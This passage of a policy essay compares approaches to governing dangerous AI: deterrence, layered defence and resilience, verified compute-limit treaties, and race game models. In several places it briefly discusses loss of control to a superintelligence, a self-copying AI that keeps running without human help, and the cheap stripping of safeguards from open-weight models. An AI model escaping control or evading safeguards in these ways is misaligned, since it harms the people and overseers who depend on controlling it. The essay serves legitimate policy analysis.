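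Players struggled with attribution in a third set of RAND games, reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. The seven two-hour sessions ran between June 2025 and April 2026, and the players included former federal officials. In the scenario, China stirred up American anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The organisers scripted that escalation, so it is not evidence of how likely China is to attack. But the players had trouble distinguishing between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to decide on a response. A government that received a "warning" from the lower rungs of MAIM's ladder could face the same confusion.

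Seeing a rival's actions clearly may not be enough for deterrence to work. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation between American and Chinese participants. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

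## The case for layered defences and resilience

People who favour putting defence first expect dangerous AI capabilities to spread regardless of what threats states make or what agreements they sign. They conclude that defences have to work against attackers who never agreed to any limits.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Many AI safety measures act on the first two steps, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who can use it. Adaptation, as the paper uses the term, acts on the last three and takes the spread of the capability as given. In the formula for expected harm, it acts on a, s and H but not on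 N.

Advocates of layered defences expect capabilities to spread because training is getting cheaper. By one estimate, the computing for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A government trying to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise ever smaller developers, and perhaps one day private individuals. Safeguards inside the models help only partly. Some developers leave them out, and thieves may steal models that have them. Small teams can also strip them cheaply from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to copy and alter.

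One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The possible responses fall under three headings:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt. States agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists together, and grid operators get better at spotting intruders early.
- **Defence** keeps an attempt from doing damage. Operators use AI to find and patch flaws, and share warnings so that one company's discovery protects the others.
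- **Remedy** limits what follows if the power goes out anyway. Hospitals have backup generators, engineers have rehearsed restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme spreads the losses.

The generators work whether or not the attackers' home country has signed any agreement. The framework also includes deterrence as one tool among several, because avoidance covers threats of punishment. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that any of them is good enough.

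*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which shares an author with the paper, later restated the idea for a general audience, using road safety as an example. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is encouraging, but it leaves out attackers such as hackers, who study their targets' defences in order to defeat them.

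In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a country's preparedness with indicators of its vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. They tried the method on Australia and found gaps in stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough overall, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough.

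### Faster defences and wider access

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar case to technologists in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers instead of slowing technology in general. Examples include air filtering and early disease detection, which protect against pandemics, and more secure software. His motive was partly political, because a body strong enough to restrict AI everywhere might itself become a danger, while defences such as air filtering protect people without giving anyone power over them.

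In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping AI in a few hands. By "normal technology" they mean that AI will remain a tool under human control, as earlier technologies have, rather than suddenly become an uncontrollable superintelligence. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that states and rich companies can afford even the most expensive training runs. They conclude that nonproliferation would require unprecedented international coordination, and that malicious actors could ignore any licensing rules. They also think it would make society more fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

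Their alternative is resilience, which they divide into four groups of policies:

1. protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
2. building expertise in government and requiring developers to be more transparent
3. setting up early warning, incident reporting and defences against known risks
4. spreading AI and authority over it more widely, through open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one

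Narayanan and Kapoor say governments will not regret the first three whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while staying ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a government that changed course could restrict only later models.

People who favour defence disagree about how widely the most advanced systems should be available. Bernardi and colleagues hope that defenders can use these systems to fix flaws before attackers find them with weaker, widely available ones. That works only while the best systems are kept out of general circulation, and they recommend that companies release new models in stages to give society time to adapt. If developers published their strongest models immediately, attackers would get them on the same day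 as defenders, who would lose their head start. Defenders might still win, since they can examine their own systems from the inside.

### Six stages against biological attack

The most detailed plan of this kind concerns biology. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, sets out a six-stage strategy for the United States.

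| Stage | Purpose | Example of a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep dangerous tools from attackers | Compulsory biosecurity tests for advanced AI models, and screening of DNA orders |
| Detection | Notice an outbreak early | National wastewater monitoring that can pick up unknown pathogens |
| Attribution | Learn whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it began | A reference library of the genetic traces that laboratories leave in their work |
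| Readiness | Keep people and factories on standby | A reserve of private biotechnology capacity that the government can call on |
| Response | Protect people during the emergency | Faster clinical trials, and prototype vaccines for the most threatening virus families |
| Resilience | Withstand the damage and recover | Emergency teams, and more drug manufacturing at home |

The stages are meant to reinforce one another. For example, wastewater monitoring provides a baseline that helps investigators recognise an unusual pathogen, and early detection gives vaccine makers more time.

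Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider deterrence by punishment and by denial increasingly insufficient in biology. Punishment depends on identifying the attacker, but an attack can be covert or ambiguous, and proof of who was behind it may come late or remain in dispute. The threat of punishment may also fail to deter a terrorist group or a state willing to run large risks. Denial is weakening because AI design tools, cheap DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are putting work that once needed a state programme within reach of many more people. Medicine and industry depend on the same tools, so governments cannot simply cut off access to them. Pathogens also copy themselves, while defences are slow and expensive to build. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues support global guardrails on AI-enabled biotechnology but advise scepticism about how well they will work, and put the chance of preventing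 every biological incident at essentially zero.

Recovery is supposed to discourage attacks by lowering G, the attacker's gain from success. In the earlier example, the attacker had a one in ten chance of success and an expected cost of 7. If prepared hospitals and fast vaccines cut G from 100 to 60, the expected gain falls from 10 to 6 and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

However, 5 of the 7 in that example came from the risk of punishment. An attacker who is confident of staying anonymous faces only the cost of mounting the attack, which was 2, so resilience would have to bring G below 20, removing more than four-fifths of what the attacker hoped to gain. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect resilience to discourage attacks even without clear attribution. They may be right, but the defences would have to be very effective.

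The deterrent effect of resilience also depends on what the attacker wants. A group that wants mass death gains less if doctors contain the outbreak, and an extortionist gains less if a hospital can restore its own records. A group that wants attention may get plenty from an attack that largely fails. A spy keeps the stolen secrets however quickly the victim recovers, although Bernardi and colleagues suggest planting false documents among the real ones. It is hard to know how often resilience deters anyone, because abandoned attacks usually leave no record.

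This strategy overlaps with denial more than the Belfer report suggests. The report's definition of denial includes preventing an adversary from achieving its objectives, and a country that recovers quickly does that. The practical case for the strategy does not depend on what it is called or whether it deters anyone. Better monitoring and faster vaccines would be worth having against natural outbreaks even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen. Covid-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths, and the International Monetary Fund put the lost output at about $13.8 trillion through 2024.

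### Resilience between rival states

Frelinger and Mueller at RAND apply resilience to the danger of war between AI powers. Their AGI Rideout strategy responds to the danger of an all-out race for a first-mover advantage. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then gain less from striking first, and the United States would have less to fear if it fell behind for a while. The strategy aims only to avoid disaster during the race and keep the country's options open, not to win the race or slow it.

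Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Another RAND essay, *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI*, points to a weakness in the comparison. Governments had time to adjust to nuclear weapons, but with AGI they may have to build the equivalent protections in advance.

Mazarr proposes a fuller alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI programmes and misuse, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience across society, including much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and preparations for working with damaged systems. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for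 promises alone to solve the problem, but he sees the promises as a base for further steps, such as coordination against terrorists who try to use AI to make biological weapons.

Participants in a RAND crisis exercise also prioritised having stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before the crisis began, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

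Mazarr's argument depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no state would gain total dominance at a single moment. The main danger would be a growing series of separate incidents, which sabotaging a rival's data centres would not prevent. Great powers would cause few of the deliberate ones. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

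If the forecast is wrong, resilience has a drawback, because dispersed and hardened data centres would protect a reckless project as well as a responsible one. This is why MAIM's supporters want data centres to stay vulnerable. Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold could change how both sides behave, though he thinks his strategy would still absorb some of the shock.

### Resilience as a national advantage

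Governments may not spend much on resilience for the sake of safety alone. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives them a more selfish reason. He divides the AI race into a sprint to develop advanced systems and a marathon to benefit from them. Success in the marathon depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson expects these losses to occur regularly, drawing on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways that no safety device can prevent.

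In his illustration, a country that loses the sprint but has 5% lower costs from AI incidents eventually overtakes the winner. To see when this works, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner has a five-year head start.

| Winner's yearly cost from incidents | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | Time for the runner-up to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 900 years |
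| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | About 11 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

Resilience decides the race only when the costs of AI come close to its benefits or exceed them. Jackson agrees that resilience matters less in favourable futures and presents it as a hedge, since nobody knows which future is coming. His illustration holds each country's costs constant, so it leaves out the possibility that the winner uses its head start to become more resilient too.

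### What still needs other countries

Several of these defences depend on cooperation. In the cyberterrorism example, one of the avoidance measures is an international agreement. On tracing a biological attack, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that the United States "cannot develop this capacity alone" because it needs data and samples from laboratories around the world. They also accept that securing American models and laboratories would not stop someone from making a pathogen overseas. The United States depends on a rival even for basic medical supplies. By one count they cite, China provides 92% of American imports of penicillin and streptomycin antibiotics.

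Cooperation on health has become harder. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2026, which disrupted its access to international disease monitoring, including for influenza. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Washington to work with the organisation again. They also want it to sign agreements with priority partners to share genetic data in real time, build an independent monitoring network, and start a dialogue in which American and Chinese officials and outside experts discuss DNA screening and laboratory safety.

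Cooperation on outbreak monitoring requires less of states than a universal agreement would. A network of fifty countries is useful even if a fifty-first stays out, although it could miss an outbreak that begins there. Membership also doesn't guarantee that a country will share information. The World Health Organization largely failed to get early data and samples from China, a member state, when it investigated the origins of Covid-19.

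Screening DNA orders is more vulnerable to holdouts, because a customer refused by suppliers in one country may be able to order from another. Bernardi and colleagues argue that rules on AI models will never be enough, since some permissive countries are likely to remain. The same reasoning applies to DNA suppliers. Screening can still stop some buyers and expose others, but it cannot serve as the defence that works without other countries' consent.

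Sharing information about AI itself has been similarly difficult. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues noted that Britain's AI Safety Institute had not obtained access to frontier models before their release. One reason given was the difficulty of coordinating with similar institutes in several countries.

### Who pays

The countries that most need protection often have the least money for it. Gandhi and colleagues suggest measuring vulnerability partly by poverty, weak tax collection and poor government control of territory, all of which also make defences harder to build. In the worst of Jackson's scenarios, countries that gain little from AI are harmed by its use elsewhere. Jackson argues that countries outside the development race can afford resilience more easily than those in it, because they have no huge development bills to pay off, but this advantage is little help to a government that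 cannot pay for a working laboratory network.

Belfer's answer is that richer countries should help, partly out of self-interest, because an outbreak in a poorly monitored country can spread to everyone else. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want development banks to create regional factories for tests, protective equipment and vaccines, with enough ordinary business to stay open between emergencies. The argument from self-interest is strong for contagious disease but weaker for a cyberattack on a poor country's power grid, which may not affect rich countries.

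Rich countries also neglect their own defences. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants for disease monitoring and laboratory testing. A court ordered the grants restored while the case continued, but only in the 23 states that had sued and the District of Columbia.

### Harm without recovery

Compensation can help a family after a theft, but some damage is permanent, such as deaths in a pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some AI risks could cause irreversible damage if society fails to act even briefly. None of Jackson's four scenarios involves human extinction, so his argument about long-run advantage does not cover it.

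Defenders of the position answer this in different ways. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put prevention first among their six stages, and they include in it binding rules on advanced AI models and limits on access to the most dangerous biological data. Their plan for the worst biological threats therefore relies partly on nonproliferation, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. These two reply that the most commonly cited catastrophe, an AI that escapes human control, is speculative because further research may show that the true risk is zero. They do not dismiss terrorism in the same way, and an engineered pandemic could kill millions even if no AI escaped control.

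In a January 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin wrote that if legal liability for harm proved too weak, he would favour the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies reauthorised them every week. The countries that make and host most of those chips would first have to agree to the scheme.

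## The case for near-universal, verified agreement

Buterin's last resort would need the consent of the countries that make and host most AI chips. Other researchers think governments should seek that kind of consent first. They accept that threats and defences reduce harm, but doubt that either is enough when a single successful attack could kill millions. So they would keep N, the number of actors with the capability, very small. Governments can do that only if nearly every country where someone could build a dangerous model accepts the same limits and lets others check that it keeps to them.

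### The weakest link

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. They usually assumed that the total amount was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods work differently. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone:

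X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If each landowner on a low-lying island maintains part of the sea wall, a flood comes in over the lowest stretch. The economist Scott Barrett has applied the same reasoning to smallpox, which threatened every country until Somalia, the last country with natural cases, eliminated it in 1977.

The effectiveness of controls on open-weight models depends heavily on the least strict country. Suppose nine countries would stop 99% of attempts to publish a dangerous model and a tenth would stop only 40%. Developers who want to publish can go to the tenth country, and people everywhere can then download the model, so the other nine gain little from being strict.

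Other kinds of protection are best-shot goods, for which only the largest contribution counts. One country's vaccine or software patch can protect every country that receives it. In between are what Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call weaker-link goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still help. Disease monitoring is probably one. People who put defence first tend to emphasise best-shot and weaker-link goods, whereas the case for universal agreement depends on dangers that one gap is enough to let through.

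The theory gives fairly good reason to expect cooperation among people who want the same thing. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people left the work to others least often when the good was a weakest-link one, where nobody can rely on a neighbour to make up for their own neglect. But a state that doubts the danger, or wants the capability more than it wants safety, does not have this incentive, and one such state can be enough to undo the work of the rest.

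### When one attacker is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) extends the problem from states to individuals. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade, according to the online summary *civilizational vulnerabilities*.

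Three features of the present world create the danger. States cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking even the most widely supported laws. Countries have no dependable way to solve problems that require them all to act together. And people differ so much that, in Bostrom's words, "some residual fraction of humans" would choose even the most destructive act (quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*).

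Even a small chance that any one actor will cause a catastrophe can add up to a large risk when many actors have the means. If 1,000 actors each have a 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Actors | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
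| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |

Cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 100 is a great improvement, but it postpones the likely catastrophe by years, not by generations.

Independence is a strong assumption, because attackers may all depend on the same new model or be waiting for the same defence to fail. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody can succeed, and in the tenth a new tool gives each actor a 1% chance. Each actor's average chance is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year falls from 63% to about 10%. However, the bad year would be far worse, with about ten catastrophes expected.

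It also matters which actors an agreement removes. If 900 of the 1,000 actors are careful, with a 0.01% chance each, and the other 100 are reckless, with a 0.91% chance each, the yearly risk is again about 63%. An agreement that only the careful actors joined would reduce it to 60%. Careful actors are likely to sign first, which is a good reason to doubt agreements that include only willing members.

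Defences that cut each actor's chance tenfold would help as much as a tenfold cut in the number of actors, so to show that an agreement is the best remedy, its supporters have to show that defences cannot achieve such a cut. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and infeasibly hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers may have capable AI before defenders have finished strengthening their systems. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would almost certainly produce at least one technology too dangerous to defend against. The case for universal agreement depends on this forecast or a similar one about earlier systems.

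### Before training and after it

The case for acting early is that governments can monitor the training of a model more easily than its use. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few chips in a single cluster to run it. Training on that scale takes place in large data centres, which governments can find. To control a finished model, they would have to monitor small clusters all over the world.

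Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided that they had to. The paper lists 15 developments that could prevent them and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible. The five are:

- Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, even without releasing it.
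- Such a model becomes public or a thief takes it.
- Someone releases an AI system that can copy itself and keep running without human help.
- Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.
- A new approach to AI needs far less computing, or makes models dangerous simply by running them for longer.

Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to build one capable of direct catastrophic harm, or that someone could modify to do so.

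Training such a model is on the list because nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips, and a developer could secretly keep one. Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince its rivals.

By contrast, Barnett rates a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible. Diplomatic and economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refused to comply. One reason is that a state cannot train a frontier model by present methods without tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few factories make.

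This holds only while the number of chips outside the agreement stays small in absolute terms. If the world had ten million advanced chips and the agreement covered 99% of them, the other 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run if one state gathered them. More efficient training methods would reduce the number needed.

Barnett therefore recommends some fairly cheap steps now. Governments would record where AI chips are, encourage small buyers to rent computing remotely instead of owning chips, and keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries. These steps would make it possible to halt AI development later, without halting it now.

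Barnett admits that nobody can say exactly where the points of no return are. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also means the window may already have partly closed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AI has arguably begun to speed up its own development, because coding agents now do much of the engineering. A model that could substantially automate AI research would meet Barnett's definition of catastrophically dangerous.

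### A draft treaty

Barnett is also one of the MIRI researchers who wrote the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, so the two papers do not independently support the same plan. The draft is mainly meant to prevent loss of control to a superintelligence, for decades if necessary, but Scher and colleagues expect it to reduce misuse as well.

The draft limits the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It limits computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

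| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

The ban would be stricter than a freeze because it would rule out repeating some past training runs, including the run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating on the agreement easier. People could keep using existing AI systems.

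Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites open to inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week. At that speed, they would take almost two years to reach the upper one, so a single small cluster is poorly suited to a secret banned run. Someone could go faster by secretly linking many small clusters, which the draft also forbids.

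The United States and China would join first and form the initial Executive Council, where every new decision would need the consent of both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every other state to join. They expect American and Chinese influence, the offer of access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions to persuade most of them.

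Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspections without formally becoming a party, as it has done with nuclear safeguards.

### What happens to holdouts

States that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If they still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and finally act to disrupt the work. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, so members would not have to prove a government's intentions before responding.

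The agreement therefore includes deterrence. Scher and colleagues note that chips gathered at known sites are easier to disable, and that a credible threat to disable them strengthens deterrence by denial. Barnett thinks a lasting regime probably needs credible consequences, including military force in extreme cases, but acknowledges that leaders may be unwilling to commit to it.

The main difference from MAIM is that states would agree on the forbidden act before anyone threatened to punish it. The red line would also be a number that inspectors can check, and a training run would cross it long before AI could fully automate its own improvement. This is a considerable advantage over the vague red lines Abecassis criticised, but it does not solve the problem of a powerful holdout. Pressure might well work on a small country that imports all its chips, but attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed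 state would be extremely dangerous. If the United States or China broke the rules, the other would have to respond, leaving them in much the same standoff that MAIM describes.

### When restraint is in a state's interest

The plan depends on the two leading powers wanting restraint enough to sign. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that they should want it even on purely selfish grounds. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. They then change the payoffs in three steps:

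| Assumption | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not gain lasting dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p exceeds 1/3. With the payoffs in the third row, holding back only matches racing if the state is certain that its rival will hold back too.

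Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only the order of preference, so one in three is not a forecast. The result also depends heavily on the final increase from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation can deliver what its supporters hope. In the last table, racing is still the better choice for a state that is sure its rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no firm position on that case, which they think is unrealistic because a state can influence what its rival does.

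Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident about deterrence. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do without the large data centres that saboteurs can find, so deterrence could delay dangerous AI but probably not stop it permanently. If companies learned to keep out hackers and spies, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. They leave open whether states should use deterrence, but call cooperation "robustly promising" because it can reduce the danger of AI without raising the risk of war. They do not estimate how likely states are to cooperate on the scale required.

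Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give more precise conditions. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control and harms everyone. A pausing state develops AI safely but more slowly, so it is less likely to win. The choice depends on four variables:

- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
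- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does equally well) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- C, the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- σ, the uncertainty about how to reach superintelligence and whether it is possible

Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, which the model derives from Δ and σ. A state should pause if its rival also pauses and

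C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1

It should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × r − 1

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the cost of losing control at which each state would pause:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
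| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader, Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Greater uncertainty or a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain.

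The last two rows are less encouraging. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A state that is behind must fear disaster more than the leader does before it will pause, and most potential holdouts are behind.

The severity of a disaster cancelled out in Tan's model of the race, but it affects the decision here because a state that pauses may still win. If two states are equal and σ is 0.1, a state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning safely. Pausing therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe even when the rival races.

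Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their game has only two players, who each choose once, and they expect more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. That is a serious limitation for a plan that needs nearly every state to take part. Their "pause" is also milder than the MIRI ban, because neither state gives up the chance of a safe superintelligence for decades, and one of them still goes on to get it.

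Rendall and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have created since 2023. Much of this evidence predates Trump's second term, and they quote him still insisting in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

A RAND model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) has a more pessimistic starting point. In its simplest version, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring both more growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible once the model includes growing shared dangers such as misuse. In all three analyses, agreement therefore depends on how leaders judge those dangers,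 which formal models cannot determine.

Leaders also have to believe that the other side will keep its word. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that enforceable limits could provide enough confidence without trust. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, disagrees, saying that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could verify its promises (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

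Another difficulty is that China is behind the United States in AI. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to make its technological lead permanent. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The MIRI draft gives the two countries equal votes and the same limits, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under it. Washington may therefore be reluctant to accept terms that appeal to Beijing.

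### Armies, costs and power

Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by limiting the size of training runs instead of banning particular capabilities. An army could keep its existing hacking tools, but it could not train much better AI to improve them. It would also have to open its larger chip clusters to inspectors. Barnett expects states to resist inspections of military sites and warns that some may stockpile chips before a ban takes effect. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt, and they are relying on leaders to change their minds, so the objection remains strong.

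The losses would be very large. Members would give up the benefits of more capable AI, and companies and financial markets would lose money. If inspectors could not tell permitted work from banned training, states might have to switch off their chips. Scher and colleagues reply that no government would accept even a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. This is a strong argument if one accepts the figure, but it mainly concerns loss of control. They think humanity could probably survive misuse, so a government worried only about criminals and terrorists might reasonably prefer less burdensome measures.

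Some critics worry more about the power that enforcement would require. Inspectors would examine training code and data, governments would track AI researchers, and two countries would hold vetoes over rules for the rest. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. The last of these would be weak at first because the council would start with only two members.

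Waiting to limit training could require even more intrusive powers. As long as dangerous models need large clusters to train, inspectors can mostly leave private individuals alone. If ordinary computers could train such models, governments would need something closer to the constant surveillance of whole populations that Bostrom describes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Surveillance on that scale could also radicalise some of the people it was meant to stop. Supporters can defend early limits on training as a way to protect civil liberties, if the limits work.

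### Models already released

The draft is poorly suited to the present danger of misuse because it applies mainly to models that do not yet exist. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above its upper limit, and many of them were open-weight. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can prevent people from using these.

Businesses also depend on such models. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' AI use through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. The American and Chinese governments have nevertheless begun to restrict their countries' best new models, partly because each fears that the other will use them for cyberattacks. The US uses export controls to decide who may have the most advanced American models, and China is moving towards keeping its most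 capable models closed. Self-interest may therefore limit future releases even without a treaty.

The treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would stop someone from using large amounts of compute to make an old open model much more capable, but a small team could still cheaply remove the model's safeguards.

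## The case for coalitions that do not wait for everyone

The MIRI treaty would begin with the United States and China and would need nearly every other state to follow. People who favour coalitions would start with whichever states are willing. These states would adopt common rules on dangerous AI and reserve benefits for members, such as advanced chips, the best models, cloud computing or access to their markets. As the group grew, other states would lose more by staying out, and reluctant governments might join out of self-interest.

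### How a club attracts members

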